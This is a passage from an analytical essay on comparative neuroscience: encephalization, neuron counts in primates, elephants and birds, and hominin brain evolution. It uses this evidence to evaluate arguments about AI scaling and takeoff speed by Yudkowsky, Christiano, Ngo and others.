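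A species' encephalization quotient (EQ) also depends on which species are used to fit the line that predicts brain size from body size. When the line is fitted to primates other than the great apes, the human brain is only 10 per cent away from its expected size. In *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) suggest that great apes have unusually large bodies, rather than humans having unusually large brains. If they are right, part of the human lead in relative brain size comes from comparing humans with apes whose bodies are unusually large.

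### Counting neurons

Neurons do the processing, so their number may be a better measure of hardware than brain mass. Until recently, researchers had counted them in few whole brains. Herculano-Houzel explained in Scientific American that the older method of counting cells worked properly only in well-defined, uniform regions. Her laboratory instead breaks brain tissue into a suspension of free nuclei, one from each cell. It then counts the nuclei in small samples, labelling those from neurons, to estimate the number of neurons in the whole brain.

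The counts showed that brains of the same mass can have very different numbers of neurons. In rodents, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times heavier. In primates the exponent is 1.06, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is only 11 times heavier.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cerebral cortex |
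|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The capybara, a rodent, has a heavier brain than the capuchin monkey but fewer than half as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 35-kilogram brain, about four times the weight of the heaviest known animal brain.

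The primate rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of human size, and the count was 86 billion, so Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain. The match may be partly luck, since Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion. The fit is poorer for the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain most often linked to reasoning. There the rule predicts 25 billion neurons and the count was 16 billion, about a third fewer, which she describes as slightly below expectations.

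In *The human advantage*, Herculano-Houzel (2016) attributes human cognitive ability to having more cortical neurons than any other species. The advantage doesn't seem to come from having an unusually large share of those neurons at the front of the cortex. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) describes a study by her group that found no relative expansion there. But neuron counts don't show what the neurons contribute, and Herculano-Houzel accepts that the link between neuron count and intelligence is not yet firmly established (EarthSky, 2016).

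### Elephants, whales and birds

Before anyone had counted an elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel calculated that it would have 23 billion if neuron count scaled with brain size as it does in rodents, and 241 billion if it scaled as it does in primates. She thought the rodent figure more likely. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she predicted that humans would turn out to have more neurons than any other animal.

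Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, then counted the neurons of one adult male African elephant and found 257 billion, three times the human number. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement among other things. The elephant has about 45 neurons in its cerebellum for each neuron in its cortex, while other mammals average about four. The extra cerebellar neurons may process signals from the trunk, or the very low sounds elephants use to communicate.

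The prediction for the whole brain was off by a factor of ten, while the one for the cortex did fairly well (3 billion under the rodent rule, against 5.6 billion found). The paper concludes that cortical neurons are what matter. That may be right, but the same group had earlier proposed that cortical and cerebellar neurons together track ability best. Because the group changed its hypothesis after the hardest test of it, the new version needs a test of its own.

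Whales might be a counterexample to the idea that more cortical neurons bring greater cognitive ability. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons for large-brained species such as whales and elephants, and 12 to 16 billion for humans. But in 2014 Mortensen and colleagues estimated 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the higher human figure. If that estimate is correct, either pilot whales have abilities that nobody has found or cortical neurons don't all contribute equally to cognition. Different counting methods may explain some of the gap between the estimates.

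Birds are easier to reconcile with the neuron hypothesis than with one based on brain mass. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) examined 28 species and found that the brains of parrots and songbirds contained on average about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Parrots and corvids (the crow family) also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. A macaw has more forebrain neurons than a macaque, although its brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'*, 2016).

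Bird species with more pallial neurons also seem to be more innovative, according to a survey cited in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. Innovation in the survey increased with absolute and relative brain size too. These measures rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

Extra neurons may speed up learning more than they add new abilities. Ravens have about 17 times as many pallial neurons as pigeons. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* quotes researchers who compared apes, corvids and pigeons and suggested that a surplus of neurons makes some abstract abilities easier to acquire. But it also argues that birds may need more neurons than mammals for the same computations, because their neurons lack certain long connections. If so, we can't rank birds against mammals simply by how many neurons they have.

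### A test of 36 species

The largest direct test of the link between brain size and ability is *The evolution of self-control*, in which MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. It failed if it searched the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to reach into an opaque cylinder from the side to get food. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped into the wall.

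Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Social group size was not a strong predictor, which counted against the popular idea that social life drove the evolution of this ability.

The sample contained very few birds, and studies of birds soon complicated the result. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reported that three corvid species did as well as great apes despite having far smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extended the comparison to a wider set of tests. Even great tits, songbirds with tiny brains, did well on the cylinder task, according to *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*. The commentary *Bird brains* suggests that neuron counts could resolve the conflict for corvids, since they have so many neurons.

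Parrots are a problem for that solution because they did poorly on the cylinder task, even though they have many neurons and are among the best animals at giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the task is at fault. Holding back a movement is much less demanding than choosing a delayed reward, and an animal might reach for the food out of habit or because it has never seen a transparent object. One simple task is a narrow basis for ranking species by cognitive ability.

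The pattern may also hold only in monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalyses the data and reports that brain size predicted scores in that group but not in other mammals (p = 0.71). On the A-not-B task, monkeys and apes were the only group to do reliably better than guessing. The other groups were small, however, so brain size may still matter in them. The comparison with guessing included only three bird species, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

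### From correlation to cause

Even a strong correlation across species wouldn't show that adding neurons to an animal would make it cleverer. Monkeys and apes have large brains, but they also have hands, long childhoods and complicated social lives. Any of these might improve their test scores. Hands, for example, help with a task that involves reaching into a tube. Statistical methods can account for similarities between related species, but they can't separate the effects of traits that always evolved together. Brains also differ in wiring, so a correlation between size and ability may reflect better wiring in the larger brains.

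For AI, we want to know what more hardware does when the design stays the same. Comparing members of one species comes closer to this than comparing different species. In 2013, Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations the brains differed by about 9 per cent, and females from the large-brained lines did better on a test of telling numbers apart. They also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. This is unusually direct evidence that selection for brain size can improve some ability and that it has drawbacks, but the experiment covers only a small difference in brain size and one kind of test.

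Yudkowsky put the correlation between brain size and measured IQ in humans at about 0.3. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 88 studies, Pietschnig and colleagues found a slightly lower correlation of 0.24, and their 2022 meta-analysis of more than 26,000 people put most reasonable estimates in the mid-0.20s. A correlation of 0.24 means that brain size statistically accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

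Yudkowsky warned that childhood nutrition or disease could affect both brain size and IQ. Comparing siblings removes many such influences, because they usually grow up in the same home. Early sibling studies found no clear relation between brain size and IQ, but they were small. In 2019, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 within families in a sample of 1,022 people, so brain size probably has a weak effect on test scores. We can't extend this result to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because people's brains differ in size by tens of per cent, while human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. Herculano-Houzel likewise sees no justification for inferring from differences between species that people with larger brains have more neurons or are smarter.

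Two extinct hominins also suggest that brain size is an unreliable guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 420 cubic centimetres, roughly a third of the modern human average, and was still alive about 60,000 years ago. Archaeologists found stone tools with its remains. *Homo naledi*, which lived in South Africa roughly 300,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed, had a brain of about 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. Some researchers claim that it buried its dead, but others dispute this.

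The Flores tools are simple and don't reveal what else their makers could do, but they suggest that making stone tools never required a human-sized brain. The two species also show that brains did not grow in every hominin lineage. If *Homo floresiensis* descended from *Homo erectus*, as some researchers think, its brain shrank by about half.

### Yudkowsky's argument from growing brains

Yudkowsky says that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but that we can learn little about the value of hardware from this comparison. Most of the difference between the species, he says, is almost certainly algorithmic, meaning that human brains process information in better ways, not just in greater quantity. He asks instead why brains grew at all while their algorithms were improving.

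Brain tissue uses a lot of energy that an animal could use for its immune system or muscles. If a unit of energy added more to fitness in one organ than in another, selection would favour shifting energy to the first. So in a rough equilibrium, the last unit of energy used by the brain should add about as much to fitness as the last unit used elsewhere.

Suppose a mutation lets a smaller brain do the same work. If extra thinking would hardly help the animal, or extra neurons would hardly improve its thinking, selection should favour a smaller brain. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that the returns on extra neurons and extra thinking were not diminishing sharply. He compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

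We can use a simple model to work out how steep the diminishing returns would have to be. Let n be the number of neurons, q the useful work each one does, B(qn) the fitness gained from all that work, and c the fitness lost per neuron. Selection should favour the n that maximises B(qn) − cn, where qB′(qn) = c.

- If the benefit grows as the logarithm of the work, then n = 1/c. Better algorithms leave the brain the same size.
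- If it grows as the square root, then n = q/4c². Doubling the efficiency of each neuron doubles the size of the brain.
- If it levels off faster than a logarithm, better algorithms shrink the brain.

So if B and c stayed the same and brains grew because algorithms improved, returns must have been better than logarithmic. This would be useful to know because, in the pessimistic scenario Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets returns of only log(w).

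But B and c probably changed. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution*, Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in any of the rodents and primates she compared. The extra 60 billion neurons that separate modern humans from an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain would therefore need 360 kilocalories a day. She thinks apes could not readily find that much more food on their diet, and that cooking made this possible for humans by increasing the energy they got from a meal. If cooking or better foraging reduced the fitness lost in getting each calorie, c fell. In the logarithmic case, cutting c by three-quarters makes the brain four times larger without any improvement in algorithms.

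B may have changed too. When an animal's main rivals are members of its own species, a slightly better brain can bring a large advantage, so the fitness return on intelligence can be high even if each extra neuron adds little ability in absolute terms. Yudkowsky distinguishes the fitness return from the return in ability, and the return in ability is the one that matters for AI. Growth in brain size shows only that the two returns together outweighed the drawbacks of a larger brain.

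His view that the difference is mostly algorithmic rests partly on timing. Organ size can change quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution should have done it much sooner. This assumes that hominins could have fed a larger brain sooner. If they couldn't, enlargement alone might have taken just as long. Herculano-Houzel's results don't settle whether he is right. She thinks the human advantage may lie simply in the number of neurons, but her method destroys the connections between cells before the cells are counted, and two brains with the same number of neurons could run very different algorithms.

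The fourfold growth figure is slightly high but roughly right. Herculano-Houzel predicts 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee, about a third of the human number. She estimates from skull volumes that *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had 27 to 35 billion and *Homo erectus* had 62 billion. By these estimates, the number of neurons grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 3 on the way to modern humans.

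Yudkowsky's more modest conclusion, that large gains in intelligence do not always need vastly more hardware, holds despite these objections. Hominins went from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* without a hundredfold larger brain. He was responding to people who argued that superhuman AI is impossible because each gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. However, the smaller the role of hardware in that change, the less AI developers can learn from it about the value of buying more chips. He admits that we can infer very little, quantitatively, from brain growth about the benefit of adding hardware when algorithms stay the same.

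### Neural scaling laws and Sutskever's plot

AI researchers have measured how much a fixed design improves when it is made larger. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and recorded their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell as a power of the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network), with an exponent of about 0.076, so quadrupling the parameters cuts the loss by about 10 per cent if the model has enough training data. Results of this kind are called neural scaling laws.

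AI scaling laws have the same mathematical form as the brain-body law, but they relate size to performance rather than one size to another. The closest animal equivalent is a plot of test scores against neuron counts, but the species in it differ in wiring, senses and upbringing as well as in size. Scores on a cylinder task also have no fixed relation to prediction loss. A 10 per cent fall in loss might make little difference to some tasks and make others possible, so we cannot convert the step from chimpanzee to human into a step along a scaling curve.

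Training data makes the comparison harder still. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2022 that developers make the best use of a given amount of computation when they increase data in proportion to parameters. A human has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee but doesn't get three times as many years of experience before adulthood. Either brains follow a different rule, or humans learn more from each year, perhaps by learning from other people.

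Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, showed a plot of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Most mammals lay near one line, while hominins followed a steeper one. He had already argued that pre-training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text, would end in its current form because data was not growing as fast as computing power. He took the hominin line as a precedent for biology finding a different kind of scaling, and suggested that AI might find one too.

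The steeper slope shows that hominin brains grew quickly relative to hominin bodies. It doesn't show that hominins got more ability from each gram of brain, which is what an AI developer would want to know. The slope is steep largely because hominin bodies changed so little, and it depends heavily on the body mass assumed for *Australopithecus*. If *Australopithecus* had a 450-gram brain and a 65-kilogram modern human has a 1,350-gram brain, the slope between them is 1.4 for an *Australopithecus* weighing 30 kilograms, 2.3 for one weighing 40, and 4.2 for one weighing 50, compared with 2/3 in Jerison's formula. Estimates of body mass from fossil bones are not precise enough to support much reasoning from such a number.

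Another difficulty is that, on Herculano-Houzel's account, hominins evolved larger brains but kept the usual primate relationship between brain mass and number of neurons. That looks more like ordinary scaling than a new kind. The contrast between rodents and primates might be a better precedent, because the exponent relating brain mass to number of neurons differs between them. But monkeys and apes share the primate exponent with humans, so it can't explain what set hominins apart. The exponent also describes how densely neurons are packed, not how much each one contributes to thought.

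## Whether the short path from apes to humans implies fast AI gains

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to *Homo erectus*, and less than two million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. Some forecasters infer that the last stretch was easy, and that AI will quickly reach human ability once it gets close. The argument measures difficulty by time, so it doesn't depend on what extra neurons contributed. But it assumes that how long evolution took is some guide to how long engineering will take.

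### The argument in premises

The fullest version is Yudkowsky's, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection took several hundred million years to produce *Homo erectus*, starting from animals with very simple nervous systems.
2. It then took less than two million years to produce *Homo sapiens*.
3. If natural selection made a change quickly, the change was not very difficult for natural selection.
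4. Engineers find nothing harder than natural selection did, and they have no special trouble with the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.
5. So engineers who have built an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* should soon reach the level of *Homo sapiens*.

By the dates given earlier, the evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.7 million years, or 0.3 per cent of the time that natural selection needed to get from the first nervous systems to *Homo erectus*. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, and progress followed the same proportions, they would reach the level of *Homo sapiens* less than three months later. Yudkowsky says only that he would be astonished if the rest took another 90 years.

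Like Shulman, he thinks that engineers can reach designs that have no useful intermediate forms. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which is efficient but has evolved only a handful of times. He therefore expects nothing to be harder for engineers than it was for natural selection.

This gives an upper limit on difficulty, but not a useful forecast. If engineers merely match natural selection, they will cross the last stretch within 1.7 million years. To get a useful forecast, Yudkowsky has to assume that the difficulty curves for engineers and for natural selection have similar shapes. He admits that engineers might instead find everything up to *Homo erectus* far easier than natural selection did, and the rest only slightly easier. He considers this improbable because no observation supports such an irregularity, and because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture.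 Anyone who could build *Homo erectus* could already build a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum and a limbic system, so he thinks comparatively little would remain to be done.

But this defence applies only if engineers build something like *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky says that if he learned both steps had taken equally long, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* by some unrelated method, much as chess programs beat people without playing as people do. AI has developed in something like this way. Language models trained on human writing can solve mathematical problems far beyond any early hominin, yet they never went through a stage of making hand axes. It is hard to say when, if ever, they were at the level of *Homo erectus*, so the argument has no clear date to start counting from.

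### How quickly one mutation spreads

Yudkowsky uses the mathematics of mutations to argue that a head start of hundreds of millions of years is less intimidating than it sounds. A new mutation with advantage s in a population of N has a chance of about 2s of spreading, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. He applies these formulas to an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000. The mutation has a 6 per cent chance of spreading, so it has to occur about 17 times, on average, before one copy spreads. That copy then takes 2 × ln(500,000)/0.03, or about 875, generations to spread.

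The table repeats the calculation for smaller advantages, with 25 years to a generation.

| Fitness advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 |
| 0.04% | 0.08% | 65,600 | 1.6 million |

Population size matters much less. Geneticists often estimate the effective breeding population of early humans at around 10,000, and a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage would take 614 generations to spread through a population of that size.

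Yudkowsky infers from these formulas that the returns on each brain mutation did not fall off significantly. If each new improvement had brought a much smaller advantage than the one before, nearly all the later mutations would have disappeared by chance and hominin brains would have stopped improving, which they did not.

The formulas support a weaker claim. A mutation with an advantage of 0.04 per cent could barely have spread in the 1.7 million years between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. The advantage of a typical mutation could therefore have fallen from 3 per cent to 0.04 per cent, a factor of 75, and such mutations could still have spread. But that fall would also have made each mutation 75 times less likely to succeed, so evolution would have slowed unless far more useful mutations were occurring. This rules out a collapse in returns, but a decline by a factor of two or three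 would be hard to detect.

As with brain size, these returns in fitness can differ from returns in ability. Yudkowsky gives the example of sexual selection. If everyone tries to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer than the rest, a tiny gain in ability can bring many more children. An AI that becomes slightly better at working out the shapes of proteins doesn't get a similarly outsized benefit.

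The formulas are also limited to one new mutation, which they follow from its first appearance. Brain size depends on many genes that already vary within a population, so selection can change the average just by making some existing variants more common. Breeders rely on this, and researchers used it to produce larger-brained guppies in two generations. A trait can therefore change much faster than the table suggests.

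### The pace of hominin brain growth

Dates alone don't measure cognition, so Yudkowsky points to the wider record, including throat shapes, tools, campfires and skulls, which he says looks like steady or moderately accelerating progress. Researchers have since analysed the skulls in much more detail.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, assembled 285 measurements of skull capacity, along with dates and estimates of body mass. Because the dates, body masses and family relationships of fossils are uncertain, they ran each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees. They found that brains grew relative to bodies over the lifetime of individual species, and did so faster in later species. This growth was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and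 *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. They found no significant additional trend from one species to the next. They see this as evidence against the view that brains grew in brief bursts between long periods without change.

Others see exactly such periods. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 specimens and found four phases:

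| Period (million years ago) | Brain size in the lineage leading to humans |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 | Little net change |
| 2.0 to 1.5 | Increase |
| 1.5 to 0.7 | Little net change |
| 0.7 to 0.01 | Increase |

The boundaries are blurred by several hundred thousand years. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) also reports repeated periods of stasis, and argues that brain size would have grown more smoothly if social life or other processes within species had driven the growth. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (2013) describes a gradual trend with large steps about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago. In the earlier step, brain size grew by 80 per cent as *Homo erectus* appeared, at a time when many temporary lakes filled the East African Rift.

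Part of the conflict arises because Püschel and colleagues adjust brain size for body mass, while Gingerich uses volume alone. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that brain growth was at first closely linked to body weight and became more independent of it only in the last 500,000 years, so some of the early increase came with larger bodies.

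There is reasonably good evidence that hominin brains grew relative to bodies at an accelerating rate. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) compared several models of this growth. Models with acceleration fitted clearly better than those without it. Adding a steady push towards larger brains improved the fit only slightly.

Yudkowsky's claim that progress was not slowing down therefore holds for brain size, apart from a slight shrinkage since the last ice age. But if Gingerich is right, brains hardly grew for nearly half of the time between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. In that case, either cognition improved during that period through changes that don't show up in skull volume, or the improvement took less than 1.7 million years.

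### Genetic changes behind the larger brain

The short interval would be less surprising if a few changes to brain growth were enough to turn an ape brain into a human one. Newborn humans have brains of about 400 cubic centimetres and newborn chimpanzees about 145, according to *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* (2013). Adult humans have about 1,350 and adult chimpanzees about 385. Human brains are larger at birth and then have a growth spurt in the first two years, which chimpanzee brains lack.

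In 2005 the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium counted about 35 million single-letter differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, plus about 5 million insertions and deletions. Most of these probably have little or no effect. The changes that biologists have linked to brain size often act on progenitors, the cells that multiply in the fetal brain and then turn into neurons. One extra round of division in every progenitor would double the number of neurons. A chimpanzee's cortex has about 8 billion neurons, roughly half the human number, so one extra round would account for most of the difference.

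*Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) lists five families of duplicated genes that researchers have linked to the expansion of the human frontal cortex. Most of the human-specific genes began as incomplete copies of an older gene, and in several cases the shortened protein interferes with the original or modifies what it does. *NOTCH2NL* helps progenitor cells renew themselves, and *ARHGAP11B*, *TBC1D3* and *CROCCP2* increase their number. *SRGAP2C* instead delays the maturing of synapses, the connections between neurons, and increases their density, so it may alter how the brain learns as well as how it grows.

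Experiments support these roles. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) reports that extra *NOTCH2NL* activity multiplies progenitors in mice and in human cells. When researchers disabled two of the *NOTCH2NL* genes in lab-grown human brain tissue, the progenitors turned into neurons too early. Among living people who lack a copy of the genome region containing these genes, 72 per cent have abnormally small heads, and among those with an extra copy, 42 per cent have abnormally large ones. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* (2025) adds that one of the *NOTCH2NL* genes works with a gene from the neighbouring *NBPF* family.

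However, these genes are not the whole explanation. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* (2024) accepts that *ARHGAP11B* produces folds in the normally smooth brains of mice and marmosets, but argues that human-specific genes alone may not be essential for most of the expansion. A chimpanzee's cortex has nearly five times as many neurons as a macaque's, a difference that no human-specific gene can explain. Chimpanzees and gorillas also seem to have acquired extra copies of *NOTCH2NL* independently, though their copies may not work.

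The timing is also a problem. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* (2025) dates the partial duplication that created *ARHGAP11B* to about 5 million years ago, but hominin brains stayed close to ape size for roughly another 3 million years. In 2016, Florio and colleagues found that the gene's effect on progenitors depends on a later change to a single letter of DNA. That may explain some of the delay, and a lack of food may explain more of it.

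Genetic evidence makes it plausible that a few mutations greatly enlarged the human brain. This is weaker evidence for fast AI gains than it might seem, because AI developers can already enlarge a neural network by changing a few numbers in a program. They would learn more from the genetic changes that improved how human brains think and learn, but geneticists understand those changes much less well.

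### Christiano's objection

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the most influential objection to the argument in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes and examines it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. The dispute is over whether takeoff will involve a discontinuity, a jump in capability far above the earlier trend.

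Christiano argues that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. It favoured other traits, which overlap only partly with the abilities that later gave humans their advantage. Simple changes could therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology without being selected for. Once circumstances made such abilities valuable to individuals, selection could shift towards them quickly, and the result would look like a jump.

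Maize shows how this can happen. Its wild ancestor, the grass teosinte, has small ears with about a dozen hard kernels. After farmers began choosing plants for food, the ears came to carry hundreds of kernels within several thousand years. The farmers had changed which traits helped a plant reproduce, and that can explain the difference without assuming that the grass crossed some threshold.

Christiano adds that selection acts mainly on individuals. Human intelligence is extremely useful to groups, but someone who passes on knowledge to the next generation gains little personally. Natural selection never favoured anything like "humanity dominates the world". AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI to grow much more smoothly, and he expects AI systems somewhat less capable than humans to be far more useful than chimpanzees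 are.

The changing-target account weakens the argument even if we aren't certain it is true. Let q be the probability that the account is true if intelligence has no special threshold. If the account is true, we should expect the jump from chimpanzees to humans. So the jump has a probability of at least q even without a threshold, and seeing it can multiply the odds in favour of a threshold by at most 1/q. For someone who gives the account a one-in-three chance, human evolution can at most triple those odds.

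Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one, but by "slow" he means that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be faster growth than any in economic history. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the change of target doesn't explain enough. Selection for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people produced brains that could also design nuclear power plants. Only a modest number of genetic changes separated these brains from those of apes. So there must be designs in which a small change brings a very wide range of new abilities, even if nothing selects for that range. Christiano's objection doesn't remove this evidence that such designs exist, but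 the evidence leaves open whether developers will find one before they have built many systems of intermediate usefulness.

Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, also traces the jump to a peculiarity of evolution. He argues that in other species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only slow genetic change carries over to the next generation. If humans pulled ahead because they escaped this restriction, AI would jump in the same way only if it faced a similar restriction and then escaped it.

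### Whether chimpanzees were close to acquiring culture

Ngo tests Christiano's objection with two questions. The first is whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and he gives a 50 per cent probability that they would. The second is whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more capable, and he gives a 30 per cent probability that they will. He admits that he can't define either question precisely. He later explained that by simple changes he meant changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce.

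Chimpanzees have good general cognitive and social skills, but they have no language and do little teaching. Ngo thinks the most likely explanation (45 per cent) is that natural selection did not directly favour cultural skills. Language, for example, is useful only when there is both a speaker and a listener, and listeners risk being deceived. This explanation fits Christiano's objection best. But Ngo has a doubt about it, because chimpanzees and other animals evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, probably by starting among relatives. If simple culture would have been even more useful, it is odd that it didn't evolve in the same way.

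He puts a 40 per cent probability on advanced cultural skills being of little use to an animal without human-level general and social skills. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The skill then lasts on average for 1/(1 − p) rounds of copying, counting the one that fails. Raising p from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the average from 10 rounds to 20, and raising it to 99 per cent brings it to 100. Small improvements in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile. If AI has similar thresholds, developers could still see a jump even if they had selected for usefulness all along.

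But this calculation covers only one skill. Some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the easy ones would begin to last while the hard ones were still dying out, and the total stock of culture might grow fairly smoothly.

The remaining 15 per cent goes to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for a species to acquire without other advanced abilities. Human infants learn language very easily, and this may depend on earlier improvements in general cognition. In this case too, some AI abilities might improve quickly once their prerequisites were in place.

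Ngo's question about developers comes from the history of AI. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised a simple kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). While researchers overlook a good idea, computers keep getting faster. If more computing power makes a new idea more valuable, an idea that arrives late can produce a bigger jump than it would have earlier. If computing power can instead substitute for ideas, its steady growth makes progress smoother. Ngo suspects that AI has moved from the second case towards the first.

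Developers may also fail to select for the abilities they want. They often train systems on whatever they can measure and hope that broader abilities follow, as with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Useful abilities would then appear as a side effect of training for something else, much as Christiano describes human evolution.

If the two probabilities were independent, Christiano's objection would have only a 15 per cent chance of passing both tests. That figure is too low, because developers don't have to find every good idea for progress to be smooth. They may only need to keep choosing the most useful systems available, without delaying any very large improvement for too long. An AI system can also be valuable while it is still bad at parts of a job, because people can make up for its weaknesses, whereas an animal has to manage everything itself. Ngo concludes that the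 objection is plausible but "far from fully convincing", and moves only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Whether selection on brains became stronger

The argument so far assumes that every million years of evolution represents the same amount of effort. But as hominins came to rely more on their brains, cognition would have decided more of the competition between them. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*. An increase of about 350 times would be enough for the last 1.7 million years to contain more selection for better brains than all the earlier time since the first nervous systems. Engineers might then find the last stretch as laborious as everything before it.

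Yudkowsky thinks selection on brains almost certainly increased, and Püschel and colleagues infer that its strength differed between hominin species and periods. But an increase by a factor in the hundreds is hard to believe. Selection works through differences in how many offspring individuals leave, which limits the total amount of selection in any generation. If brains already accounted for a twentieth of that total, their share could grow at most twentyfold, and the last stretch would then be equivalent to 34 million years at the old rate. Nobody has measured that share, but it was probably not tiny, because nervous systems help almost every animal find food and escape danger. Generations were also much shorter for most of our ancestors than for hominins, so the last stretch is an even smaller fraction of the history when measured in generations rather than years.

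Yudkowsky had also heard claims that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold after farming began. Much of that change may have affected skin colour or the ability to digest milk and wheat. In any case, the speed-up came long after *Homo sapiens* appeared, so it can't lengthen the interval in his argument.

However, the acceleration in brain growth does not show that brains became easier to improve as they got better. Stronger selection could also have caused it, even if each unit of selection brought the same improvement as before. Yudkowsky accepts this and claims only that returns were not falling steeply.

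As further evidence for that claim, he argues that if each improvement in cognition were much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has taken over the niche by having far better poisons than the rest. By contrast, chimpanzees did not develop even a simple language while hominins were developing a complex one. But this is weak evidence if chimpanzees were never under the same selection, as Christiano holds. Humans also had close competitors until recently. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out only about 40,000 years ago.

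### What elapsed time measures

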